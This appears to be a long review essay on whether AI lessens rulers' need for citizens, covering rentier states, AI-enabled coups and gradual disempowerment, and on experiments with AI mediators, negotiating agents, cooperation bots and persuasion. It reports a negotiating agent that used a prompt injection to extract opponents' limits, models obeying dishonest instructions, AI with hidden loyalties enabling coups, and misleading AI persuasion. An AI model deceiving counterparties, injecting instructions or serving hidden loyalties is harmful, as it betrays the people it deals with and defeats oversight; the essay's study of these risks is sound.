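Rulers have needed fewer people before, when they stopped relying on mass armies. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways created the mass army and that missiles ended it. Before railways, armies mostly ate what they could find nearby, so an army of several million men would soon have starved. Trains could bring food and ammunition to armies of that size, and the telegraph let commanders direct them. In the late twentieth century, precision weapons let states strike from a distance, which made huge armies less useful.

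The study covers 443 cases between 1600 and 2000, each a year in which one of 13 great powers was at war. The average wartime army had about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Armies stayed just under 2% of the population for the first three centuries, then rose to 3.4% in the twentieth.

Onorato and colleagues tested whether army size changed after three dates, allowing for lasting differences between countries. After 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war, armies were about 2 million larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available, that share fell back to roughly its level before 1859, though the great powers have fought few wars since then. They found no jump after 1789,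 even though many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army by persuading citizens that a war was their own.

A more direct test gave similar results. Countries with more railway track mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. The railway result would be misleading if governments had built railways because they expected to fight, but other research suggests that such governments mostly took control of existing lines instead of building more track. There is no similar check on the missile result.

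The study measures the size of armies, not what soldiers received in return. Onorato and colleagues point out that recruiting from the whole population requires equal rights more than democratic ones, although some countries did adopt universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. China's communist army recruited in the 1940s while land reform was abolishing landlords' privileges, and its soldiers never got competitive elections. Rulers could also recruit soldiers from abroad. In several important battles towards the end of the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command.

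Votes have also spread without mass armies. By the 1850s nearly all white men in the United States could vote, although its peacetime army had fewer than 20,000 soldiers. And rulers did not take votes back when they stopped needing so many soldiers. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It ended the draft two years later and has not raised the voting age since. This is reassuring but only a partial test, because the government still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

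### Governments that live on oil

A state with enough oil can do without most people's taxes and much of their labour. Political scientists call it a rentier state because its income resembles rent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses such states to illustrate what AI might do everywhere. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

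The Gulf monarchies fit this description, but they also show that a ruler can need people without sharing power with them. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, and the country depends on their labour. These workers have almost no political rights, because the government can send any of them home and hire someone else. Citizens, a small minority, get generous benefits and do much less of the work. So workers gain leverage only if they are hard to replace or can act together.

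Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Researchers disagree about how typical it is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy from about the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to collect most of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the income from AI goes to the state, to a few companies or to the public.

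*Position* (2026) makes the same comparison with oil and proposes that governments pass a "token tax" on the use of AI before they lose any incentive to look after their citizens. But a government funded by a token tax would itself be a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues raise the general problem that redistribution may replace lost wages but makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them.

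Giving people property instead of a yearly payment might avoid this problem. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, suggests giving everyone some capital at birth, possibly paid for by a tax on robots. As adults they could manage it and spend the returns. A government would find it harder to confiscate millions of people's property than to cut a benefit, but the plan would still depend on the government respecting property rights after it no longer needed the owners.

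### Democracy's other causes

Rulers may also have shared power for other reasons, and AI doesn't threaten all of these equally. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the literature and finds three main reasons why elites accepted democracy. As countries grew richer and more equal, elites had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. Elites also needed willing soldiers and an educated workforce.

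von Knebel doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. This isn't very strong evidence against the theory, since strikes and crowds can threaten a government without any guns. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives that threat much more weight, because unrest once endangered both the lives of the elite and the output of their factories.

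The elite may also have wanted democracy because it benefited them. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite favoured a wider franchise because it made politicians compete by offering public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for small groups. This fits the table above, in which supporters do better in a larger coalition. AI threatens this reason for democracy least, because the rich would still want honest government even if they employed nobody. They might care less about public health, though, if they could live apart from the public.

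### How the AI versions differ

Kulveit and colleagues describe how governments could come to need their citizens less without anyone planning it. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. AI could reduce each of these needs through a series of reasonable decisions, as officials automate whatever machines do better and states that hold back fall behind. Citizens might keep voting but have less and less influence. Eventually rulers may lose control too, because they rely on AI systems for advice they can't check. Large organisations would then keep running without any group of humans in charge of them.

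"The Intelligence Curse", a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on investment in people. Governments and companies now pay for schools, training and health partly because productive people make them richer. If they earn more by investing in AI, they will spend less on people, just as a government with oil may neglect its schools. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, starting by hiring fewer junior staff. Unlike the others, they would tackle the problem mainly by preserving the need for people. They want AI tools that make individuals more productive and that those individuals control, so that people remain worth bargaining with.

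In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought warn of a deliberate and much faster change. Someone who wants to seize power now has to persuade many soldiers and officials to help, or at least not to resist, but might need very few of them if AI systems did their work. Their concerns are AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties built in by its developers, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. For a coup, AI would only have to replace the people who could stop it, not most workers.

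Carvalho goes furthest, exploring an unlikely but extreme outcome that he calls a tail risk. A family that owns a car factory now needs workers to make the cars and customers to buy them. With good enough AI, it could switch the factory to making robots and have the robots build its houses, grow its food and teach its children. It would then need neither workers nor customers, and since it sold nothing, the state would have very little to tax. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants. This is the only version in which the market shrinks along with the state, whereas economic models otherwise tend to predict wider markets.

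Carvalho also argues that people could become replaceable without any further improvement in AI. If an AI program improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85% of them, fewer students will bother to learn programming well, and the same program might beat 95% of the next generation.

von Knebel is more concerned with the kind of government than with the number of people. Automation would reduce the need for workers and soldiers, and might also remove a traditional weakness of dictatorships. The Soviet Union couldn't process enough information to plan its economy well, but a future dictatorship with AI might. von Knebel suggests that the most stable autocracies could resemble the Gulf states, which keep their citizens fairly content with public services. In such a country the population could stay as large as before while its political role almost disappeared.

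### Why rulers might go on needing people

No ruler can force everyone to obey all the time, so rulers need to seem legitimate enough that most people pay taxes and follow the law without being made to. This need protects people, but it will protect them less if AI makes force easier to use. Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments, which bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and then had less unrest. Legitimacy will keep protecting people only if those who carry out a ruler's orders are willing to refuse illegitimate ones, as human soldiers sometimes are. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. If that worked and nobody could secretly undo it, automating the army might not remove this check on rulers.

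Competition between states might also favour large ones. In Turchin and colleagues' account, war was the main reason large states formed, and no ruler wants to be the weaker neighbour. But competition only protects people if they add to a country's strength. If power comes from chips, electricity and land, a ruler might want more territory without wanting more citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will harm people instead, because a country that keeps humans in charge for the sake of its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't.

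Making the machines still requires many people, however. Carvalho notes that one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company makes the equipment that prints them. Both rely on thousands of suppliers. The family with the robot factory would still be part of a worldwide trading network whenever it needed a chip. To be independent, it would need robots that could reproduce that whole supply chain, or a stock of machines that lasted for generations. This is a good reason to think the largest markets will outlast the need for ordinary soldiers and office workers, though a supply chain could eventually need far fewer people than it employs now.

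The most hopeful reply is that voters will act while they still have leverage. Boix thinks elections can restore balance after a shock, because politicians who ignore widespread hardship lose office. They could retrain workers, redistribute income or even block some uses of AI. Between 1800 and 2007, no democracy collapsed in a country with an income above $10,000 a head, in 1996 dollars. Of the 69 collapses in that period, half happened in countries below $2,500 and another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000.

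That record comes from a period when rich countries needed their workers, so it can't show what wealth would do without that need. Boix considers the possibility that income was only a proxy for equality, but argues that the wealthy mind taxes less in very rich countries. The record since 2007 is also less comforting. V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, though Hungary's income is well above the old threshold. According to another study that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid breaking down.

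Voters can act in time only if the change is gradual enough for elections to keep up, and if politicians answer to voters more than to donors. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign money until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. A sudden coup would leave voters no time to act, and although gradual disempowerment might leave them years, they may not notice that they need to act until their votes have stopped mattering.

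Owners' attitude to democracy may depend on whether they can move their wealth. Those who can take it abroad have less to fear from voters, because no government can tax them heavily. Boix expected digital know-how to be easy to move, which would help democracy survive. Von Knebel worries that data and computing power may be harder to move, like oil. Both could be partly right, since a trained model can be sent abroad in seconds but a data centre and its power station can't. If most of the value lies in data centres, governments will find AI easier to tax, and its owners will have more reason to oppose the voters who want to tax it.

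Lastly, people might keep some work because others want a human to do it. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and defendants a human judge. Boix distinguishes partial automation, in which highly skilled people are still needed, from full automation, in which nobody is. In 2021 he thought partial automation was more likely. It would leave some people with leverage, but not necessarily very many. Work gives people power over a ruler only if the ruler would be hurt when they stopped doing it. Engineers who maintain the power stations could hurt a ruler by striking, but musicians probably couldn't, even if everyone preferred human music.

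### People whom nobody powerful needs

Even if all these protections fail and a few thousand people control machines that meet all their needs, the other eight billion people could go on working for one another, as they mostly do now. They would have the same skills as before and would still need food, houses and medical care. If they did keep working for one another, the largest cooperating group would hardly shrink, though it would be much poorer than the few who had left it.

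So the last step of the argument needs the further premise that the people left out lose the means to cooperate among themselves. This could happen in at least two ways. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A farming village can't feed itself if a data centre has bought its fields, however well its people cooperate. Or rulers might see large organisations as a threat and use automated police to prevent them from forming.

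Carvalho compares this to colonialism, which took land from indigenous peoples and banned many of their customs. Many of their societies could no longer keep up ways of working and living together that had lasted thousands of years. The comparison helps distinguish being unneeded from being dispossessed. If people keep secure rights to land, energy and basic AI tools, they can do without the elite nearly as well as the elite can do without them. Whether they keep those rights depends partly on how well organised they are when demand for their labour starts to fall.

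### Small groups with powerful weapons

A separate claim, easily confused with the fear of coups, is that AI will help small factions do great harm, for example with engineered pathogens, cyberattacks or swarms of drones. Destroying things is much easier than governing, so a faction that can shut down a city's water supply can't necessarily run the city.

A lack of expertise used to limit the harm that violent groups could do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. If AI could supply the missing skills, a much smaller group might be able to make such weapons, provided it could also get the materials and carry out the laboratory work.

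This could affect group size in opposite ways. A ruler who has to worry about many small groups might try to keep more people content, which would increase the number he needs to please. Von Knebel raises this possibility about autonomous weapons, which some experts expect to become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. If so, votes and benefits could still be a sensible way to keep the peace even after mass armies had gone. But the threat from small groups would also be a reason to watch everyone more closely, and a ruler with cheap surveillance might prefer that.

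Fear might also make people want to live in smaller communities of people they trust. Suppose one person in a million would use a terrible weapon if he could make it alone. A country of 100 million would have about a hundred such people, and a community of 100,000 would probably have none. A well-guarded border would make the small community safer if the weapon were a bomb, but it would help much less against a contagious disease, which could spread there after being released by any of the 8,000 such people in the world.

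Protection against such a weapon would require rules that nearly every country enforced. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" similarly argues that if destruction became easy enough, civilisation might survive only with very intensive policing and effective global government. The danger would then give states a reason to cooperate on a larger scale than ever before, but it wouldn't make rival governments trust one another. It also wouldn't give ordinary people much leverage, because a government can have good reason to watch people whose work it no longer needs.

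## Experiments with AI mediators, negotiators and group members

Most claims about what AI will do to large groups can't be tested yet. But researchers have put AI into small groups as a mediator, a negotiator or an ordinary member, and measured whether people agreed more, traded better or cheated more.

### A mediator for five people

An AI mediator drafts statements or proposals meant to win agreement among several people. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

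Each member spends five minutes writing privately what she thinks about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group. A second model, trained on people's earlier rankings, reads each member's opinion and predicts how she would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as votes and shows the members the most promising drafts. The members then rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the members rank those too, and finally they choose between the best original and the best revision. The whole process takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another.

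How the system counts votes matters because language models often produce several drafts that are nearly the same. Suppose three of the five members prefer a compromise and two prefer something else. If the compromise appears in two similar versions and only first choices count, its supporters might split two to one, leaving neither version ahead of the alternative. The Habermas Machine uses complete rankings and a voting rule that similar drafts can't distort in this way.

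To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate, with a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a fairly small margin, given that the human mediators were amateurs and could not revise their statements after hearing criticism. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative but no fairer.

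The groups also became a little less divided. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the average change was equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group. In a separate trial, 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups remained as divided as before.

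The mediation seems to have helped, but a human mediator may help about as much as a machine. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, the groups converged by a similar amount. The machine's main advantage may be speed, since it takes seconds and a person takes several minutes.

A mediator could win approval by siding with the majority. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by measuring where each statement lay between the two sides' opinions. Dissenters made up 29% of the members on average, and the first statements gave their views the same weight. After members criticised these statements, the weight rose to 36%. Members still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

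The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change, so mediation apparently had the least effect where people held their views most firmly.

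Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after the sessions, so their study can't show whether anyone still held the new view a month later. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that a chatbot's effects lasted a month, though the chatbot was used to persuade individuals rather than to help a group agree.

Some critics object to leaving out the conversation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. People who have met and come to trust each other may be more willing to carry out what they agreed. The experiments can't settle this, because members only endorsed a paragraph about the voting age. They didn't have to carry out an agreement or sacrifice anything for a joint gain.

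### Would it work for a thousand?

Five people can usually cooperate without AI, so AI mediation affects the size of the largest cooperating group only if it works for far more people. Tessler and colleagues think it could, because newer language models can process a thousand opinions at once. The opinions in their experiments averaged 65 words, so a thousand would total 65,000 words.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later analysis of the Habermas Machine, is more cautious. The easiest way to get a thousand people to endorse a statement may be to make it short and bland. People would also struggle to check the statement against a thousand opinions, some of which the machine might have made up.

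The analysis suggests merging small groups in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Each of the 111 statements would be based on only ten opinions or ten earlier statements, so a person could check any of them.

If each stage took 15 minutes, as in the experiments, time would hardly limit the size of the group. Each tenfold increase in people adds only one stage, so a thousand people would need 45 minutes and a million would need 90.

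But opinions could get lost between stages. Suppose 30% of the residents hold some view, and a statement includes a view only if at least six of the ten inputs support it. If residents are seated at random, about five of the hundred tables would include the view in their statements, and it would almost certainly disappear at the next stage. The Habermas Machine treats minorities better than this rule, but Tessler and colleagues tested only a single stage.

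People might also care less about the result in a larger group. Members of the small groups usually felt that they had affected the outcome. A member of a group of a thousand would have much less reason to feel that, and may be less willing to accept a statement she dislikes.

Large consultations have worked without AI, though slowly. The same analysis describes how American patients, doctors and other experts took 20 years to work out a new formula for allocating donated kidneys. The formula weighs ten variables and won wide praise. An AI mediator that saved even a few of those years would be valuable, but it could not have replaced the transplant system's authority to apply the formula to patients it disadvantaged.

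### Israelis and Palestinians

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test, conducted during the war in Gaza with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one.

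The participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. Nobody had time to vote on everything, so software estimated the missing votes. One of the two methods it used to find common ground scored each answer by the percentage who agreed with it on the side that supported it least. If 95% of one side and 60% of the other agree with an answer, it scores 60. An answer with 78% and 74% scores 74 and ranks higher, even though its average support is lower. This prevents the side with more participants from outvoting the other.

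A language model turned the highest-ranked answers into clear statements, with the aim of keeping the participants' own words, which carry a lot of political meaning in this conflict. Human experts reviewed the statements before the final vote. At least 84% of the participants on every side supported each of the final statements, five of which were addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region.

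Konya and colleagues' work with Israelis and Palestinians is encouraging because the conflict was real and the group was about twenty times as large as those in the Habermas Machine experiments. But it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. The participants had also chosen to work for peace, and a random sample of Israelis and Palestinians might have agreed on much less. Konya and colleagues describe their work as a case study, not as research.

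The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), the network that took part in the exercise, held a larger one in June 2025. According to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in a digital dialogue and a poll on how to end the war and advance a two-state solution. So the method can apparently handle several hundred people. The second exercise used different questions, so it doesn't show whether the first group still stood by its statements. The participants in both exercises had no power to commit a government or an armed group to anything.

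### Agents that bargain for their owners

Most experiments on negotiation involve only two agents at a time. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which the researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. All the negotiators ran on the same small model and differed only in their instructions. They held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

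Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals. They got a smaller share of the gains from each deal than colder agents did, but in the lease and job negotiations the extra deals more than made up for it. Dominant agents got a larger share of each deal, but the total gains for the two sides to divide were smaller. Researchers have found similar results among human negotiators.

The agent that was best at claiming value cheated by using a prompt injection, a message that tricks another AI into following the sender's orders. The injection, which was included in the agent's instructions, made opponents reveal how much they were prepared to offer. The agent also ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so leaving opponents dissatisfied didn't harm its dealings with future partners, but it did lower its place in the competition, which counted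 opponents' satisfaction. Another agent, instructed to prepare thoroughly before bargaining, had the best combined results and closed 81% of its deals.

When negotiating agents run on different models, the one with the stronger model usually gets the better deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle in pairs over real products, from electronics to houses, with no people involved. Compared with a pair of equally strong agents, sellers with the weaker agent received 9.5% less on average, and buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more.

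Some agents also made plain mistakes. One small model went over its owner's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Several agents told the seller their budget, and the seller then asked for that full amount, even when it was above the list price.

Those models are old now, but the problem persists with better ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that agents running on frontier models still exploit one another's biases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining over supply contracts and found that more capable models realised more of the possible gains and more reliably refused contracts that would leave them worse off. If everyone had a capable agent, both sides of a negotiation could therefore benefit.

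### A market run by agents for real people

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how its model Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without consulting them again. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents listed more than 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an employee bought the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

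Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, it gave about half the participants a weaker model, Haiku, instead of the stronger Opus. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against an average price of about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Instructions mattered a lot in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, but every agent there used the same model and the entrants had practised writing instructions.

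The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Anthropic points out that the volunteers were its own staff and the market wasn't very competitive. People selling unwanted belongings to colleagues may also not care much about a few dollars.

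### Would the weaker side leave?

A worse price isn't usually a reason to stop trading, so the market won't necessarily shrink if some people have weaker agents than others. In Project Deal, the owner of a broken folding bicycle got $65 for it through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Selling it for $38 may still have been better than keeping it.

Businesses with thin margins are more vulnerable. Suppose a shop has sales of $100,000 and costs of $95,000. If a weak agent lowers its prices by 9.5%, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the shop takes in $90,500 and loses $4,500. It would have to cut its costs, get a better agent or close. Getting a better agent seems the most likely response if one is cheap and the shop notices the problem.

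The lost deals may matter more for group size than the lost dollars. In the real market, the average person took part in between five and six deals, so losing two would be substantial. People with weak agents would still belong to the market but would cooperate with fewer others. None of these studies shows whether people eventually leave, because testing that would require a market that ran for months and let them go elsewhere. On present evidence, unequal agents mostly change who gets the gains from trade.

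### Bots and planners among people

Even very simple bots can help people coordinate. In a 2017 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, groups of 20 players had to choose colours so that no two neighbours in a network had the same one. Each player could see only their neighbours. In some groups, three of the players were bots. Bots that occupied central positions and sometimes chose a colour at random cut the typical time to a solution by more than half compared with groups of people alone.

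Random choices helped because groups tend to get stuck. Every player may be avoiding as many clashes as possible, yet one clash remains that nobody can remove without temporarily creating others. A bot can break the deadlock by making a bad move. At the same ratio of three bots to 17 people, a network of a million would need 150,000 bots, which wouldn't be hard to supply. But all the players wanted the same thing, so the game had no free-riders or conflicts of interest.

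In 2023, Kevin McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI "social planner" in a game where groups of 16 people decided each round whether to pay to benefit their neighbours in a network. The planner recommended which links to make or break. By the end, 78% of players were cooperating, compared with 43% in groups whose links never changed. The planner moved free-riders into small neighbourhoods of very cooperative people instead of isolating them, and many began to contribute.

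An AI can also propose rules for a group. In a 2022 study by Raphael Koster and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, groups of four people with unequal amounts of money chose how much to put into a common fund. An AI designed a rule for sharing the proceeds that took into account how much each person could afford to give. Most players voted for it over human-designed rules.

These results come from short games for small amounts of money, and they don't show that anyone became more cooperative after the game ended. The planner could also give uncooperative players more generous neighbours, a power that is rare outside the laboratory. Governments, for example, can't easily do this with tax evaders. A social media company could do something similar through the accounts it recommends, but it would need a reason to put cooperation ahead of advertising revenue.

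*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to sustain cooperation in a whole population. In some of these models, the benefit depends on how strongly players copy whoever is doing best. The models usually treat the agents as independent, but if one company owned all of them, it could make them cooperate for years and then change their behaviour overnight.

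### Delegation and cheating

Agents can also make people less honest. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 on 13 studies with thousands of participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and could earn more by overstating them. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine and only had to tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy, between 12% and 16% were honest.

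People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to explicitly tell a machine to cheat. Far more stayed honest when they had to give it explicit rules. Language models usually obeyed openly dishonest instructions, while human agents often refused them, even though complying would have earned them more. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat at this task worked better than a general appeal to honesty.

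Each participant made the decision alone, so these studies have no group size in the usual sense, and they don't follow anyone beyond the experiment. They are still relevant to large groups, where strangers can trade partly because most people don't cheat even when they could get away with it. If delegation weakens that habit, the group has to monitor its members more, which could offset some of the gains from easier bargaining. Han and colleagues treat the long-run effect of delegation on honesty as an open question, and the answer probably depends a good deal on whether developers build agents that refuse to cheat.

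### A thousand agents that agree

Some experiments involve only AI agents. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) asked how many agents can agree on an arbitrary choice. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then sees which option each of the others currently favours and chooses again, until each has had about ten turns. The group stays together if all the agents agree and otherwise splits in two.

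To measure how strongly agents follow the majority, let m be the share of the group that favours the first option minus the share that favours the second. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then roughly

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent effectively tosses a coin. If β is 1, it picks the first option with a probability of 60%, which is the same as the present majority, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, and the majority soon grows.

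A larger group needs a stronger force, β, to reach full agreement. Even when everyone else favours one option, an agent picks the other with a probability of about e^(−2β). If β is 2, about 18 of a thousand agents would dissent at any moment. To bring the expected number of dissenters below one, β must exceed half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for a thousand.

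For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a critical size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still comfortably above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the critical size grows exponentially with a model's ability. That seems broadly right for the models they tested, but GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo and its critical size was less than a tenth as large. De Marzo and colleagues also timed GPT-4 Turbo's groups of 1,000 only once, because the runs were expensive.

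All these models are now out of date. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that large numbers of newer agents can work together on a complicated task. The attack wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and hundreds of the agents in that test didn't join it.

The comparison with humans also somewhat favors the agents. De Marzo and colleagues use Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200, as the human limit. But people don't need to know one another to make an arbitrary choice together, as millions of drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road.

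More importantly, agreement among agents isn't the same as cooperation among people. The agents gave up nothing by agreeing, because neither option was worth anything to them. A thousand agents with one owner represent only one person, and if each had a different owner, a strong majority force would make them bad representatives. For example, an agent representing a resident whose child has asthma shouldn't accept a factory's offer just because 9,000 other agents have. Agents loyal to people who disagree would probably find it harder to agree than copies with nothing at stake.

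### From hundreds to millions

No trial described here combined a large group, a real conflict and a real sacrifice by the people who agreed. The Israelis and Palestinians had a real conflict, but endorsing a statement didn't oblige them to give anything up. Anthropic's employees handed over real goods, but they were colleagues with no quarrel. McKee's players could lose money by cooperating, but each group had only 16 people and the sums were small.

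A larger group is also likely to include more people who would sabotage an agreement. Suppose one person in 250 would try to trick an AI mediator with a prompt injection. A group of five would have about a 2% chance of including such a person, while a group of a thousand would have about a 98% chance. So a mediator that works well for five honest volunteers might fail in a city, even if it is just as good at finding common ground there.

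Dissenters are also harder to ignore in a country than in an experiment, where the majority can simply outvote them. If 84% of a country of ten million support a settlement, the 1.6 million who don't can strike, start a party or take up arms. A mediator might reduce their number, but the country would still need some way to get the rest to abide by the settlement.

| Trial | Size of group | What people had at stake |
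|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | 5 people | An opinion |
| Konya and colleagues | More than 100 people | A real war, but no power to end it |
| ALLMEP, 2025 | About 500 people | The same |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 2 agents | Prizes for the best instructions |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 agents | Nothing |
| Anthropic | 69 people, 2 in each deal | Belongings worth about $20 each |
| Shirado and Christakis | 17 people and 3 bots | Small payments |
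| McKee and colleagues | 16 people | Small payments |
| Koster and colleagues | 4 people | Small payments |
| Köbis and colleagues | 1 person and a machine | Small payments |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Up to 1,000 agents, no people | Nothing |

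## Whether AI divides the public or gives it common ground

A settlement that 84% of a country supports will last only if most of the other 16% accept it. They are more likely to accept it if they trust the count, can follow the debate in a language they know, and think of the winners as their own people. AI could make each of these conditions more or less common.

### How much people need to share

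Trade requires less common ground than other forms of cooperation. A buyer and a seller who agree on the goods and the price can trade for decades while disagreeing about vaccines and the existence of God.

Farrell and colleagues see elections as a little like prices, because both turn scattered opinions into one result that people can act on. But unlike a buyer, who can refuse a price, someone who dislikes a law still has to obey it. Voters therefore need to agree on some facts, above all who won, though they can still disagree about what the winner should do.

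Armies demand the most of their members, since soldiers may have to die for people they have never met, yet they can manage with surprisingly little common language. The Austro-Hungarian army gave its commands in about 80 German words, and officers learned their regiments' languages for everything else. It fought for four years in the First World War, then fell apart within weeks as the empire's nationalities declared independence. Defeat and hunger contributed a lot to the collapse, but a larger shared vocabulary probably wouldn't have prevented it.

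Researchers distinguish ideological polarisation (how far apart people's opinions are) from affective polarisation (how much the two sides dislike each other). Affective polarisation probably matters more for whether a large group stays together, because people can share a state for centuries while disagreeing about taxes, but have a reason to leave if they see their neighbours as enemies.

### Persuasion by machine

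Some people fear that AI will drive groups apart by telling each one whatever will persuade it most. The trials so far mainly show how persuasive AI is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat about it by text for around 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

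Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points and AI moved them by about 14. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than AI, even after some of the debaters had practised against it. AI seems to have won by making so many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them.

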